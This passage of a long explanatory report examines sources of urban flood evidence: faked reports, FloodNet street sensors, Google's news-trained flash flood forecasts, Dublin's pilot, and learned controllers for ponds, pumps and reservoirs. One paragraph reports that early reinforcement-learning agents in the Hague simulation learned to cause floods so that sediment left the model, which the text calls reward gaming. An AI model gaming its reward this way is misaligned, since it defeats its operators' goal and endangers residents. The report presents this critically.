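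In *Railways*, the transport minister Hendy (2025) told the House of Lords that Network Rail treated the picture like any unconfirmed report, such as a phone call from a member of the public. In such cases it slows or stops trains and sends staff to inspect, while others check cameras, drivers' reports and structural sensors. This was reasonable, because a train on a broken bridge would do far more harm than a delay. But it means that one convincing picture can stop a railway line until the inspection is finished.

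The picture appeared just after a real earthquake, when damage was plausible. Someone who wanted to close a road in Norfolk could likewise report a flood on a low street during heavy rain, and the check that Praharaj and colleagues designed would probably accept it. Several false reports close together would raise one another's proximity scores. A plausibility check can filter out careless reports, but a city needs independent evidence from the street to catch well-timed false ones.

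### Measuring the water from above

FloodNet, a project of two New York universities and several city agencies, provides such evidence. Its sensors hang from street signs and other posts, typically 3 m above the ground. Each sends ultrasound pulses downwards and times the echo. If $c$ is the speed of sound and $t$ the time for the round trip, the distance is

$$z=\tfrac12\,c\,t,\qquad\text{and the depth is}\qquad D=z_{\text{dry}}-z.$$

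The dry distance $z_{\text{dry}}$ is the median of the readings from the previous three nights. If it is 3.00 m and the echo now gives 2.80 m, the water is 20 cm deep. The sensor takes seven measurements every minute and sends their median. During a tidal flood in Queens in July 2021, its readings were within a few millimetres of measurements made with a ruler.

Sound travels faster in warm air, so the sensor corrects for temperature. Direct sun can make the sensor hotter than the air, so it overestimates the distance to the water and underestimates the depth. In a week of tests, the error reached 73 mm, although 89% of daytime readings stayed within the project's tolerance of 25 mm. A shallow tidal flood on a sunny day could therefore go undetected.

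Any object under the sensor, like water, makes the echo return sooner. Mydlarz and colleagues first set depths below 10 mm to zero, then remove readings that change in ways water depth rarely does. The depths in this table are invented.

| Depth each minute (mm) | Likely cause | Test | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0, 300, 0 | Passing van | Rises more than 254 mm in a minute | Removed |
| 0, 200, 5 | Pedestrian | Returns to within 10% of the jump | Removed |
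| 0, 150, 152, 149 | Bag of rubbish | Jumps from zero, then stays within 10% | Removed |
| 0, 40, 75, 110 | Flood | Rises steadily | Kept |

The limit of 254 mm a minute leaves a margin for sudden floods. It is nearly three times the rise of 91 mm a minute that Mydlarz and colleagues report during Hurricane Ida in 2021, although they call it six times the fastest rise they had measured.

From October 2020 to May 2023, the sensors recorded 6,641 events deeper than 10 mm. By hand, the researchers identified 360 as floods and 7 as snow, which left 6,274 false events. The filters removed 5,038 of these, or 80%, and kept every flood. However, 1,236 false events remained, so only about 22% of the events that passed the filters were floods:

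$$\frac{360}{360+7+1236}\approx 0.22.$$

Many of the rest may have been too shallow or brief to matter, since the pilot sent alerts only when water was at least 7.6 cm deep. Even so, a city that closed a road every time a sensor detected something would often close a dry road.

Lost data make filtering harder. Of 21 sensors that ran from October 2022 to April 2023, six delivered less than half of their readings. If only one reading arrives during a flood, the software can mistake it for a pedestrian. When readings are sparse, the software checks for recent rain before it deletes anything. The equivalent check for tides was still in development, so the system could discard a tidal flood in dry weather. Mydlarz and colleagues planned to switch to the mobile phone network and store readings on the sensor.

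Even an accurate reading needs interpretation. Many sensors stand over the pavement, and New York's kerbs are usually about 15 cm high. Such a sensor reads zero when 15 cm of water covers the road, and only 15 cm when the water on the road is 30 cm deep, enough to stop a car. Snow can also look like a flood because it builds up gradually, and all seven snow events passed the filters. After one snowstorm, FloodNet NYC posted a notice on its home page that the readings probably reflected snow. Depth readings alone can't distinguish snow from water, but adding a thermometer would make this possible in most cases.

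### What the sensors cost and who uses them

The parts for one sensor cost less than $200 in September 2023, not counting installation and upkeep. New York City had 87 sensors in place across its five boroughs by February 2024. The designs are public, and researchers are adapting them in New Jersey, Brazil and Puerto Rico, according to NYU Tandon's *New York City's flood sensors inspire global networks to monitor street-level flooding*.

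Emergency managers are the most obvious users of the street sensors. During Hurricane Ida, a FloodNet alert told the city's emergency management agency about flooding in part of Brooklyn 50 minutes before the agency received any other notification. Residents have used a sensor to check whether they can get through on an important road that floods about twice a month. *Making waves* (2022) says researchers can also feed the measurements into flood models. The sensors give them ground truth that is independent of simulations and witness reports. FloodNet also publishes its flood events as open data.

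The sensor network still covers only a small part of New York. Mydlarz and colleagues note that thousands of places in the city are at risk of flooding, far more than the network is likely to reach. For most streets, reports and forecasts will remain the only evidence of flooding.

### Combining three sources on one street

A hypothetical street has a forecast, a sensor over the pavement and people who may report a flood. The city classifies each source as "flooded", "passable" or "unknown", using 30 cm of water on the road as the dividing line. A sensor that has lost its signal counts as "unknown", as does a lack of reports. If two sources are classified as "flooded", the city closes the road. If only one is, the city warns drivers and immediately checks the street by camera or crew, and it counts the findings as evidence from people on the spot.

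| Situation | Forecast | Sensor | People | Action |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Storm, sensor offline | Flooded | Unknown | Flooded | Close |
| Cloudburst that the rain gauges missed | Passable | Flooded | Flooded | Close |
| Snow under the sensor | Passable | Flooded | Unknown | Warn and check |
| Faked picture | Passable | Passable | Flooded | Warn and check |
| Forecast too high, crew finds little water | Flooded | Passable | Passable | Keep open |

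Under this rule, the road closes when at least two of the three sources indicate a flood. Fifty accounts posting the same picture count as one source. A single source still prompts a warning and a check, because a lone witness may be right, for example about a burst main just outside the sensor's view.

Suppose each source detects 80% of floods and gives a false alarm on 10% of the occasions when the road is passable. If their errors are independent and all three are working, at least two will agree on a flood with probability

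$$3(0.8)^2(0.2)+(0.8)^3\approx 0.90,$$

and on a false alarm with probability

$$3(0.1)^2(0.9)+(0.1)^3\approx 0.03.$$

The combination therefore finds more floods than any one source and closes the road wrongly less often.

This gain depends on the sources being independent, and in Norfolk they may not be. In October 2021 the city began sending floods calculated by FloodMapp's model to Waze, where they appeared automatically as hazards, according to a post on Waze's website. Drivers can confirm a hazard in the app, and Coverager's *FloodMapp integrates with Waze* says that these confirmations help validate the model. But a driver who has just seen the warning may confirm it after passing a large puddle. If all drivers simply repeated the forecast, it would hold two of the three votes, and the combined result would have the forecast's original 80% and 10%. The city should therefore count only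 reports from drivers who had not already seen the warning, or ask for a photograph that staff can compare with a street camera.

Shared rainfall data can create the same dependence. If the city filters drivers' reports by how much it rained, as Praharaj and colleagues did, an error in the rain gauges affects both the forecast and the filter. In the storm of August 2026, Norfolk's airport gauge missed most of the rain in Ghent. A city relying on that gauge could have forecast too little water and then rejected reports from drivers who saw more. For this rule, the city should judge reports by evidence from the street, not rainfall.

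Floodwater can rise too quickly to wait for a crew to provide a second source. At the rate of 91 mm a minute that FloodNet measured during Ida, water rises 30 cm in a little over three minutes. In an underpass or another place that fills this quickly, the second source has to be automatic, such as a camera or another type of sensor with its own power supply and network connection.

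## Google's 24-hour flash flood forecasts for cities

News articles are another source of flood reports, and they cover many cities that have no street sensors. In March 2026 Google began publishing flash flood forecasts for urban areas up to 24 hours ahead. It trained the forecasting network on 2.6 million flood records that Gemini, its large language model, extracted from the news. Each forecast covers a cell of 20 by 20 km, more than twice the area of Norfolk, so a city can use it to put crews on alert but not to choose which street to close. Google reports that in many countries the model does about as well as official flash flood warnings do in the United States. The comparison leaves out an advantage of the official warnings, which is that they cover much smaller areas.

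### From news article to flood record

Flash floods often happen far from any river gauge, so researchers have few measurements to train a model on. The Global Disaster Alert and Coordination System (GDACS), a disaster list that the United Nations and the European Commission maintain, has about 10,000 entries, mostly for high-impact events. *Introducing Groundsource* (Zlydenko, Mayo and Cohen, 2026) describes how Google built a much larger dataset from news reports of floods since 2000. Software processed over five million articles to build it, according to *google groundsource explorer*, a guide to the data.

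The table follows an invented article through the process. A Portuguese-language newspaper publishes it on Friday 8 August 2025.

| Step | What the software does | Result for this article |
|---|---|---|
| Select | Keeps articles that are mainly about flooding | Kept |
| Translate | Separates the text from the rest of the page and puts it into English | "Last Tuesday, water entered homes in two neighbourhoods" |
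| Classify | Gemini separates real floods from warnings, policy meetings and talk of future risk | Real flood |
| Date | Gemini works out relative dates from the date of publication | 5 August 2025 |
| Locate | Gemini picks out the places, and Google Maps supplies their outlines | Two neighbourhood outlines |
| Combine | Groups reports by place and date, and drops events larger than 5,000 square km or longer than 7 days | Two records |

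Each record contains an identifier, the outline and area of a neighbourhood, and the first and last day of flooding. It doesn't show the extent or depth of the water. It also has no link to the source article, as the pseudonymous analyst rdjarbeng (2026) points out in *Dissecting Groundsource*, so outsiders can't check the record against it. A storm that floods a dozen neighbourhoods can produce a dozen records, so 2.6 million is not a count of separate floods.

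Several steps can introduce errors. For example, "last Tuesday" might mean the Tuesday of the week before, and two towns can share a name. Google's researchers checked 400 random records by hand and found that 60% had both the right place and the right time. They judged 82% close enough to be useful, for example because the record named the correct district or was within a day of the flood's peak. The margin of error is about five percentage points for the 60% figure and four for the 82% figure.

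If the sample is representative, nearly half a million records are not accurate enough to use. Some of the "useful" ones may also be unsuitable for forecasting. A date that is off by one day is good enough for a history of floods, but a model that forecasts a single day could learn to link the flood with the wrong day's weather.

Zlydenko and colleagues also report that Groundsource contains 85% to 100% of the severe floods that GDACS recorded between 2020 and 2026. This is good evidence that news reports cover nearly all major floods, but we can infer little from it about small ones.

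The number of events depends heavily on how the software divides and merges reports. *Groundsource*, a conference abstract from the same team (Zlydenko, Mayo and colleagues, 2026), gives about 800,000 events and an estimated precision of 75%, perhaps for an earlier version. To build the *HazMiner dataset*, another group used language models to search 6.4 million articles from 2017 to 2024 and found only 21,411 floods and 3,606 flash floods.

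### What the network predicts

For each cell, the network estimates the probability

$$p=P(\text{flash flood within 24 hours}\mid W_{\text{past}},\,W_{\text{forecast}},\,S),$$

where $W_{\text{past}}$ is the weather of the previous seven days, $W_{\text{forecast}}$ the forecast for the next 24 hours, and $S$ a set of fixed features such as terrain, soil and how built-up the area is. The network is an LSTM, the type that Bowes and colleagues used for Norfolk's groundwater.

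Zlydenko and Cohen (2026), in *Protecting cities with AI-driven flash flood forecasting*, explain that the model uses only weather data available worldwide: rainfall products from NASA and NOAA, and forecasts from ECMWF and Google DeepMind's weather model. Many countries lack the radar and detailed maps that other flash flood systems need, so using global data lets Google cover far more of the world. The coarseness of these data also determines the size of the cells.

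Google limits the forecasts to cells with more than about 100 people per square km, or roughly 40,000 people per cell, where there are more news reports. Google's *How does the Urban Flash Flood Model Work?* calls the feature a beta version and warns that it can't predict floods from failed dams or levees. The inputs it lists don't include tide levels, so the model could miss a tidal flood like Norfolk's in November 2026.

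An earlier version used no news data. In *Closing the Gap in Pluvial Flash Flood Prediction*, Zlydenko, Mayo and colleagues (2025) trained a similar network only on the US Storm Events Database, an official record, and found that it also had promising skill in other countries. Google's launch post does not compare the two versions. Testing both on the same floods outside the United States would show how much the news data improve the forecasts.

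### Two lists of floods, two scores

Google tested the model on periods and places left out of training, which is much stricter than the random splits in several of the Norfolk studies. It measured precision against Groundsource, so an alert counts as correct if the news reported a flood in that cell on that day. It measured recall against GDACS, which lists mostly severe floods.

By contrast, the US National Weather Service has counted detected floods and false alarms together in its verification reports, according to an appendix from the National Academies. Using two lists probably raises both of Google's scores. Groundsource includes many small floods, so an alert has more chances to match one, and severe floods are usually easier to predict than minor ones. Because the scores are based on different lists, they can't be combined into a single measure such as F1.

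Zlydenko and Cohen argue that the true precision is higher than the measured one, because some floods never reach the news. If the press reports a share $r$ of the floods that the model correctly predicts, then

$$\text{measured precision}=r\times\text{true precision}.$$

If true precision were 50% and the press covered 60% of floods, measured precision would be 30%. The researchers checked 100 alerts per continent by hand and found that many apparent false alarms were real floods, which supports their argument that the measured figure is too low. Errors in Groundsource can also make it too high. An alert that matches a wrongly placed record counts as a success, and an alert for a dry cell might also count if only one corner of its large district flooded.

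Google shows the model's scores as coloured maps, with a scale that stops at 50%. It leaves out countries with fewer than 10 recorded floods because their scores would be too uncertain. Even with 10 floods, a model that predicts four of them could plausibly have a true recall anywhere from 12% to 74%.

### The comparison with US warnings

As a benchmark, Google scored the National Weather Service's flash flood warnings by the same two measures and found 22% recall and 44% precision. Google concludes that its model achieves similar results in many of the countries that floods affect most often.

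Google's forecasts and National Weather Service warnings serve different purposes. The Weather Service warns of a flash flood only when one is imminent or has started, according to Newser's *US has never had more flash flood warnings* (2025). It measures lead time in minutes and, since fiscal year 2010, has checked each warning only against floods in the warned area, according to NOAA's *Severe weather warnings for flash floods*. Google converted these warnings to its own cells and 24-hour periods, so a warning for a few neighbourhoods at 4:20 pm counts the same as an alert for a flood in a 400 square km area at some point that day.

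The conversion could also lower the measured precision. Suppose the National Weather Service issues perfect warnings for squares with sides of 10 km, and each warned area has a flood at a single point. If Google counted every cell that a warning touched, a square of side $a$ placed at random on the grid would touch on average

$$\left(1+\frac{a}{20}\right)^2=\left(1+\frac{10}{20}\right)^2=2.25$$

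cells. Only one of those contains the flood, so these perfect warnings would score a precision of $1/2.25$, or 44%. The match with the published figure is a coincidence, since real warnings vary in size and Google does not explain its conversion rule. But the example shows that a low score on this grid need not mean poor warnings.

Other parts of the comparison favour the official warnings. The forecasters who issue them can wait until a storm appears on radar, whereas Google's model has to rely on a weather forecast. After the conversion, a warning that names the wrong side of a town still counts as correct if the flood is in the same cell.

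The 22% recall may also be misleading, because GDACS lists floods in general, including slow river floods, for which the National Weather Service has a separate warning. If half of the US floods on the list were slow river floods and forecasters rightly issued no flash flood warning for them, recall for the rest would be 44%. The same problem lowers the score of Google's model, so it affects the absolute figures more than the comparison.

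A fairer comparison would be with the US government's excessive rainfall outlook. *Improving flash flood forecasts* describes it as a scheduled forecast, one to three days ahead, of the probability that rain will exceed the amount likely to cause flash flooding. Google could score the outlook and its own model on the same floods with the same lead time.

Official services elsewhere report much higher detection rates, but they measure them differently. The Flood Forecasting Centre's *annual review 2024 to 2025* reports that the British service predicted 82% of 390 surface water impacts two days ahead, at county scale. The review's daily table shows a raised flood risk somewhere, from any source, on almost half the days of the year. Frequent alerts for large areas make high detection rates easier to achieve.

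### One cell is larger than Norfolk

A single forecast for a cell of 400 square km could cover all of Norfolk and part of its neighbours. Google averages the weather data over each cell, which hides local cloudbursts. If 150 mm of rain falls on 10 square km and 30 mm on the rest of the cell, the average is only 33 mm. A forecast can also place a storm 20 km from where it breaks, and the alert then goes to the wrong cell.

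A cell's probability says very little about any particular street. Suppose the model gives a 40% chance of a flash flood, and a typical flood covers 2% of the streets in the cell. The chance that a given street floods is

$$0.40\times0.02=0.008,$$

or less than 1%. Low streets have a higher chance than this and high ones a lower chance, but the city needs its own maps or a street model to tell them apart.

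The forecast is better suited to decisions that cover the whole city, such as clearing drains or keeping a night crew on standby. If standby costs $5,000 and would prevent $20,000 of damage in a flood, it is worth paying for when the probability of a flood is above 25%. This calculation works only if floods follow about a quarter of the forecasts that give a 25% chance. Google reports precision and recall but not this match, so a city would have to check it using past forecasts for its own cell.

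The absence of an alert is much weaker evidence than an alert. If a cell floods on 5% of days in the rainy season, and a model predicts 30% of those floods and is right in 40% of its alerts, then an alert raises the chance of a flood from 5% to 40%, while a day without one lowers it only to about 3.6%. A supervisor can reasonably call in a crew because of an alert, but shouldn't send a crew home because no alert was issued.

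### Where the news covers few floods

Africa has about 17% of the world's people but 4.2% of the records in Groundsource, according to rdjarbeng. He or she suggests that many local outlets are not online and that local radio leaves no text to search. Many African languages are also not among the 80 that Google processes. The places with the fewest gauges therefore also tend to have the fewest flood records. News coverage doesn't follow the size of floods either, a point *Uneven Coverage of Natural Disasters in Wikipedia* (2020) makes about an older flood archive that also relies on the news.

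In training, a flood that the press misses counts as a day without one, much as an unreported street counts as dry. If the press covers a quarter of floods in some region, regardless of the weather, a network that learns the region's records perfectly will predict

$$0.25\times P(\text{flood}),$$

so a true chance of 60% becomes 15%. A network trained on many regions at once might do better, because it can apply what it learned about heavy rain in well-covered cities. But it might also use the fixed features to recognise poorly covered places and learn that floods there are rare. In the study of 108 German wells, a network used site features in much this way, as labels for individual wells.

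Coverage has also grown. rdjarbeng found that 65% of the records date from 2020 or later and only 1.5% from 2000 to 2009. Much of this growth comes from the spread of online news, so the records can't show whether floods have become more common.

Zlydenko and Cohen report that the model does as well in South America and South East Asia as in the richest countries. They acknowledge that they can't estimate its accuracy well in many African countries, which have little flood data apart from Groundsource. A city there could compare a rainy season of forecasts with the records of its fire service, hospitals and road crews, though one season would give only a rough estimate of local accuracy.

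### Dublin's forecasts from its own records

Dublin is testing a flood warning system that relies on local data. Dublin City Council and the infrastructure company EMR developed it from ten years of records, according to South East Radio's *AI Flood Prediction Project Could Be Rolled Out Nationwide*. It uses river levels, rainfall patterns and forecasts from Met Éireann, Ireland's weather service. Costa (2026), in *New AI early warning system for major floods to pilot in Dublin*, reports that it could give 13 to 21 hours' notice.

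| | Google | Dublin |
|---|---|---|
| Training data | Floods in the news since 2000 | Ten years of city records |
| Local measurements | None | River levels and rainfall |
| Notice | Up to 24 hours | 13 to 21 hours |
| Builder | Google | The city council and EMR |
| Testing | Maps of precision and recall by country | Pilot under way |
| Recipients | Anyone who uses Flood Hub, Google's flood website | Council staff and homeowners |

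Local measurements give the council an advantage over Google's model. A river gauge can show that the water is already high before more rain arrives, while the model has to infer this from the past week's weather. The council also knows where its drains and flood defences are.

The main weakness of local data is that ten years contain few severe floods. A flood with a 2% chance of happening in any year has a chance of only

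$$1-0.98^{10}\approx0.18$$

of appearing in the records at all. Google's model can learn from rare floods in thousands of other places, though at a far coarser scale. A city could use both kinds of forecast, one for early notice of a dangerous day and the other for its own rivers.

Ireland's environment minister, Darragh O'Brien, says the Dublin project shows real promise, but South East Radio gives no recall, precision or false alarm count. Storm Chandra, which severely flooded parts of Dublin in January 2026, would be a good test if the developers left it out of the training data. In March 2026 the neighbouring South Dublin County Council (2026) told a councillor who had proposed a similar system that localised flood prediction "presents considerable challenges", partly because river catchments vary in size and floods have many causes.

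It is also unclear whether a member of staff approves each alert before it goes to homeowners, who have few ways to check it. The council should settle this and name the person responsible before it extends the pilot.

### A company's forecast beside an official warning

On 2 December 2026, about two weeks after the Dublin announcement, Met Éireann launched public flood forecasts, with colour-coded maps for counties and coastal areas over the next three days (*New flood forecast service launched by Met Éireann*, The Irish Times, 2026). Joanna Donnelly, a former Met Éireann meteorologist, argues that the service does not go far enough (Michael, *Met Éireann launches new public flood forecasting service*, 2026). A Dublin homeowner could soon have a county map from Met Éireann, an alert from the council and perhaps a Google forecast. These may well conflict, since they cover different areas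 and periods.

Google Research describes Flood Hub as a resource for governments, aid organisations and communities at risk, and says Google works with governments, the UN and NGOs to distribute alerts. According to the NZ Herald, Google does not offer Flood Hub as a replacement for existing emergency alerts. But anyone can open the website, and a resident who sees a flood alert there may treat it as an official warning.

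Weather services want to keep issuing official warnings themselves, even where they welcome outside help. When the NZ Herald asked New Zealand's emergency management agency about Flood Hub, the agency declined to judge any private provider. It said that MetService is the government's official source of severe weather warnings and that local civil defence groups issue flood warnings. In the United States, NOAA has told Congress that it wants deeper partnerships with commercial weather companies. Testimony to the U.S. House of Representatives (2026) describes how observations from outside the core federal network help government forecasters confirm their warnings, an arrangement in which companies can supply data but public forecasters still decide whether to warn.

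The World Meteorological Organization (WMO) has long held that each country's weather service should be its single authoritative voice for severe weather warnings. The WMO's own Flash Flood Guidance System relies on trained hydrologists to interpret the model's output and issue warnings. Zlydenko and Cohen see this reliance as an obstacle to worldwide coverage because many countries have too few hydrologists. A local hydrologist may know that a drain is blocked or that the ground is already soaked, but a country without such experts may get no warning. The International Telecommunication Union (ITU), a UN agency, lists the dataset as operational in *Google Groundsource*, an entry in a catalogue of early-warning tools. The entry mostly repeats Google's figures and is not a WMO endorsement of the forecasts.

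A city is responsible for how it responds to a Google alert, even if the alert is wrong. A city with a working weather service should therefore decide in advance which actions each source can trigger. It could put crews on standby and call the official forecaster when Google issues an alert, but continue to base public warnings and road closures on official forecasts or evidence of flooding on the street. Google and the weather service may both rely on the same ECMWF forecast, so agreement between them is not always independent confirmation.

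Where no official service issues flood warnings, the city has no one to check a doubtful alert with. Passing the alert on may still be right, since residents would often get no notice otherwise. The message should name Google as the source, say that the alert covers a whole district rather than a particular street, and explain that roads can flood even on days without an alert.

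## Gates, pumps and reservoirs operated on a forecast

Learned models can also operate drainage equipment or recommend how to operate it. In simulations of Norfolk, learned controllers for pond valves cut flooding by 32% in a simplified drainage system but by only 4% in a model of a real neighbourhood. Researchers have tested such controllers with slightly inaccurate readings, but the Norfolk tests did not include a failed sensor. In Ningbo, China, a learned model already recommends reservoir releases, and dispatchers adjust the flow. One issue in a long court case over the 2011 Brisbane flood was whether dam engineers had to act on rain forecasts. The dam's owner lost at trial but won on appeal.

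### Training a controller for Norfolk's ponds

Retention ponds store storm runoff and release it through a fixed outlet. If a valve replaces the fixed outlet, an operator can drain the pond before a storm, then hold water back while the pipes downstream are full. Cities that do this mostly use simple rules, such as opening the valve when the pond reaches a set depth. A more demanding method, model predictive control, simulates many possible valve settings at every step and picks the best.

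With reinforcement learning, a program works out its own rules by trial and error. The program, or agent, receives the state of a simulated drainage system, sets the valves and gets a score, the reward. Over many thousands of steps it adjusts a neural network to increase

$$G_t=r_t+\gamma r_{t+1}+\gamma^2 r_{t+2}+\dots,$$

where $r_t$ is the reward at step $t$ and $\gamma$, between 0 and 1, sets how much later rewards count.

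Bowes, Tavakoli and colleagues (2021) tested a learning agent on an invented stormwater system with two ponds and a tidal outlet in *Flood mitigation in coastal urban catchments using real-time stormwater infrastructure control*. The agent learned to adjust the ponds' water levels before storms. It reduced flooding by 32% compared with passive drainage and by 19% compared with rule-based control. Model predictive control did 3% better than the agent but took 88 times as long to run.

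Bowes, Wang and colleagues, in *Reinforcement Learning-based Real-time Control of Coastal Urban Stormwater Systems to Mitigate Flooding*, then moved to the Hague, one of Norfolk's most flood-prone neighbourhoods. They used a drainage model that the city had calibrated to the flooding from Hurricane Matthew. Every 15 minutes, the agent receives these data:

- the depth and outflow of both ponds, and the sediment leaving them
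- the position of both valves
- the total rain forecast for the next 24 hours
- the average tide forecast for the next 24 hours

It can then set each valve anywhere between closed and fully open. For the agent trained only to limit flooding and keep the ponds near a target depth, the reward is

$$r=\begin{cases}-(V+1000\,q_1+p_2) & \text{if the forecast is at least 12.7 mm of rain}\\[2pt]-(|d_1-1.8|+|d_2-1.1|) & \text{otherwise.}\end{cases}$$

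Here $V$ is the volume of flooding across the system in that step, $q_1$ is the rate of flooding at Pond 1, and $d_1$ and $d_2$ are the pond depths in metres. The penalty $p_2$ is 1,000 when Pond 2 is above 1.75 m, the depth at which it floods the streets upstream, and zero otherwise. On a dry day with Pond 1 at 1.9 m and Pond 2 at 1.4 m, the reward is −0.4, and draining Pond 2 to 1.1 m raises it to −0.1. When heavy rain is due, the reward no longer depends on the target depths, so the agent can empty the ponds without penalty.

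### Smaller gains in a real neighbourhood

The researchers trained the agents on August 2019, a month with seven storms, and tested them on the rest of the 2010–2019 record. They also trained two agents that had to reduce sediment as well as flooding, because Norfolk must limit the sediment it sends into Chesapeake Bay. The table compares each method with passive drainage.

| Control method | Flooding | Sediment leaving the ponds |
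|---|---|---|
| Agent trained on flooding | −4% | −15% |
| Rules that hold runoff for 24 hours | +9% | −28% |
| Rules that hold runoff until it clears | +12% | −66% |
| Agent trained on flooding and sediment | +17% | −89% |
| Agent trained on flooding, then on both | +5% | −51% |

Only one of the five methods reduced flooding, and by far less than in the invented system. One reason is that the valve on Pond 1 sits halfway up the side, at the same height as the old outlet, so the agent could not drain that pond any further than before. Another may be the agent's short planning horizon. Its $\gamma$ was 0.5, so a flood one hour away counted for only 6% of its full penalty and a flood three hours away for 0.02%. The agent therefore had little incentive to start emptying a pond well before the rain.

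The rules in this test hold water back so that sediment can settle, and that water takes up space the next storm may need. They also operate each pond separately, and the researchers attribute the extra flooding to uncoordinated releases. The result therefore does not show that rules in general make flooding worse. A fairer test would add rules designed only to prevent floods.

The choice of reward can also produce unwanted behaviour. In the Hague simulation, floodwater leaves the model and takes its sediment with it. When early versions of the reward put too much weight on sediment, agents learned to cause floods because this removed sediment from the count. Engineers call this reward gaming. In an earlier test of reinforcement learning on stormwater valves, Mullapudi, Lewis and colleagues also found that the results depended heavily on how they wrote the reward.

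### Wrong readings and wrong forecasts

The Hague agents received perfect forecasts of rain and tide. In *Deep Reinforcement Learning with Uncertain Data for Real-Time Stormwater System Control*, Saliba, Bowes and colleagues (2020) had already tested agents with imperfect data on a simplified system with three ponds. From ten years of Norfolk rainfall, they picked 100 days on which the passive system flooded, then trained the agents on 85 and tested them on the other 15.

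| Data the agent received | Average reduction in flooding |
|---|---|
| Exact | 69% |
| Rain forecasts off by up to 5% for the current hour and 10% for the next | 68% |
| The same, plus water levels off by up to 10% | 73% |

The agent with the worst data did best, probably because of chance differences between training runs. Saliba and colleagues conclude that the method works well with uncertain data, but the errors they added were small. They multiplied each true value by a random number close to 1. If 20 mm of rain was coming in the next hour, the forecast was always between 18 and 22 mm, and if no rain was coming, the forecast was always zero. The forecasts therefore could not miss a storm or predict one that never came. Real forecasts do both, and Saliba and colleagues cite earlier control systems in which false alarms caused more than 80% of the forecast-based actions.

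The average reduction of about 70% also needs careful interpretation. It gives equal weight to a long, light rain, in which the agent prevented 96% of the flooding with exact data, and a heavier day-long storm, in which it prevented only 16%. The passive system used for comparison had all its valves fully open, so in a short downpour two ponds stayed nearly empty while the third overflowed. Leaving the valves half closed might have achieved part of the gain without machine learning.

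*Evaluation of uncertain signals' impact on deep reinforcement learning-based real-time control strategy* (2022) tested random and systematic errors in water-level readings. The performance of learned control varied 15% to 82% less than that of rule-based control. The study's conclusion that learned control could be used reliably in safety-critical drainage systems is too strong, because a small spread in performance doesn't rule out a rare and very bad outcome.

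A dead or stuck sensor is a more serious danger, and Saliba and colleagues did not test one. They note that a controller may never flag an impossible pond depth of zero as an error, though a person would notice it. Suppose the depth sensor in the Hague's Pond 2 sticks at 0.9 m. The agent has learned to keep the pond at 1.1 m in dry weather, so it closes the valve and keeps it closed because the reading never rises. The real water level can then pass 1.75 m and flood the streets upstream.

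### Language models at the pumps

A newer approach uses large language models to make the decision. *From Rule-based to Agentic* (Tian, Li and colleagues, 2026) simulates a sewer system in eastern China with seven pumps in two stations. The existing rules start a pump when the water in its storage tank reaches a set level. In the new system, one language model collects official rain warnings from public websites and turns them into structured data. A second model combines this data with sensor readings and written operating experience, and recommends which pumps to start early.

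Over ten storms, flooding and sewer overflow were 69% to 91% lower than under the existing rules. The total volume fell from about 1.17 million cubic metres to 264,000. Model predictive control reduced it to 172,000, but with perfect rain forecasts and complete information about the water in every pipe.

Much of the gain may come from the warnings rather than the language model, because the existing rules did not use warnings and four language models performed about equally well. Tian and colleagues did not test an ordinary rule that starts the pumps an hour before a forecast storm, which would cost less and be easier to check. Every storm in the test had a matching official warning, so the test did not cover false or missing warnings.

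The amount of flooding also changed when the researchers replaced terms in the instructions with synonyms. Even for the steadiest of the four models, the standard deviation was 4.8% of the average performance. An operator would have to treat any edit to the instructions as a change to the control system and test the system again.

Tian and colleagues added a check between the recommendation and the pumps. If the forecast rain is more than an hour away, the pumps continue to run on the existing rules. If it is due within an hour, the software adopts the recommendation only if measured rainfall is increasing or water levels at key points are already high. A false warning on a website would therefore not normally be enough to start the pumps.

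### Limits that keep a bad reading from flooding a street

The fallback to existing rules is useful because engineers know how those rules behave, but the rules also depend on sensors. In the Hague study, the 24-hour rules include an override that opens the valve fully when the pond floods. If the override relies on the same stuck sensor as the controller, it will never open the valve. A separate float switch, which closes a circuit when water lifts it, would still trigger the override.

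Software can also detect a stuck sensor by checking readings against the flow of water. Over a time $\Delta t$, the depth of a pond with surface area $A$ should change by about

$$\Delta d=\frac{(Q_{\text{in}}-Q_{\text{out}})\,\Delta t}{A},$$

where $Q_{\text{in}}$ and $Q_{\text{out}}$ are the flows in and out. If a pond of 5,000 square metres takes in 1 cubic metre a second with its valve closed, it should rise 18 cm in 15 minutes. If the reading has not moved, the software should stop using that sensor, alert a person and switch to the fallback.

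The safe valve position also depends on the tide. Opening the valve normally drains a pond, but at high tide it can let seawater in. The Hague agent learned to close Pond 1's valve when this happens. A one-way flap on the outlet would block the seawater even if the software failed. Opening a valve can also flood streets downstream, so the override needs a water-level reading from there too.

Valve speed also needs a limit. Saliba and colleagues saw their agents swing valves rapidly between closed and fully open, which real equipment may not withstand for long. A city could cap each movement at, say, 10 percentage points every 15 minutes. But fully opening a closed valve would then take two and a half hours, far too long in a cloudburst, so the emergency override has to bypass the cap. Operators need to test these rules together, and a safety case would have to include the results.

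### Ningbo's five-minute recommendations

Before every big storm, the coastal city of Ningbo must decide how much water to release from its reservoirs. Its water resources are limited, so releasing too much may leave it short later, but releasing too little may leave no room for the flood. Global Times' *Chinese cities turn to AI forecasts, smart radar networks* (2026) describes the software that helps the city decide. A machine learning model uses rainfall forecasts and current water levels to calculate how much water to release, how much the reservoirs can store later, and how much room will remain when the flood peaks. It updates its recommendations every five minutes. A linked platform shows operators the state of 16 reservoirs, so they can use spare room in one to relieve another.

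In its simplest form, the volume to release before and during a storm is

$$R=\max(0,\;V-C),$$

where $V$ is the water expected to flow in and $C$ the free space in the reservoir. With 10 million cubic metres of free space and a forecast inflow of 25 million, the reservoir has to release 15 million. If only 18 million arrives, it has given up 7 million cubic metres of drinking water for nothing. If 32 million arrives, it is short of space by the same amount. An error in the rain forecast thus passes straight into the release, however good the rest of the software is.

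Global Times reports that dispatchers adjust the releases, but it does not say who approves a release or whether dispatchers must give a reason for departing from a recommendation. The model updates every five minutes, which produces 288 recommendations a day. That is too many for anyone to examine carefully, and a tired dispatcher may start accepting them by habit. It would be more practical to require approval only when the recommended release changes by more than a set amount.

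Global Times reports that running a full flood scenario for the Yongjiang River basin now takes five to ten seconds instead of five to ten minutes. It gives no error for the predicted inflows or water levels, no results from past storms, and no count of how often dispatchers overruled the software. Its account comes from the state broadcaster CCTV and quotes a department director at a local water engineering institute. Another city should ask for the missing figures before copying the system. The speed could help dispatchers deal with uncertainty in the rain forecast, because they could run ten versions of it in under two minutes and see how much the recommended release changes.

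### What the Brisbane flood case decided

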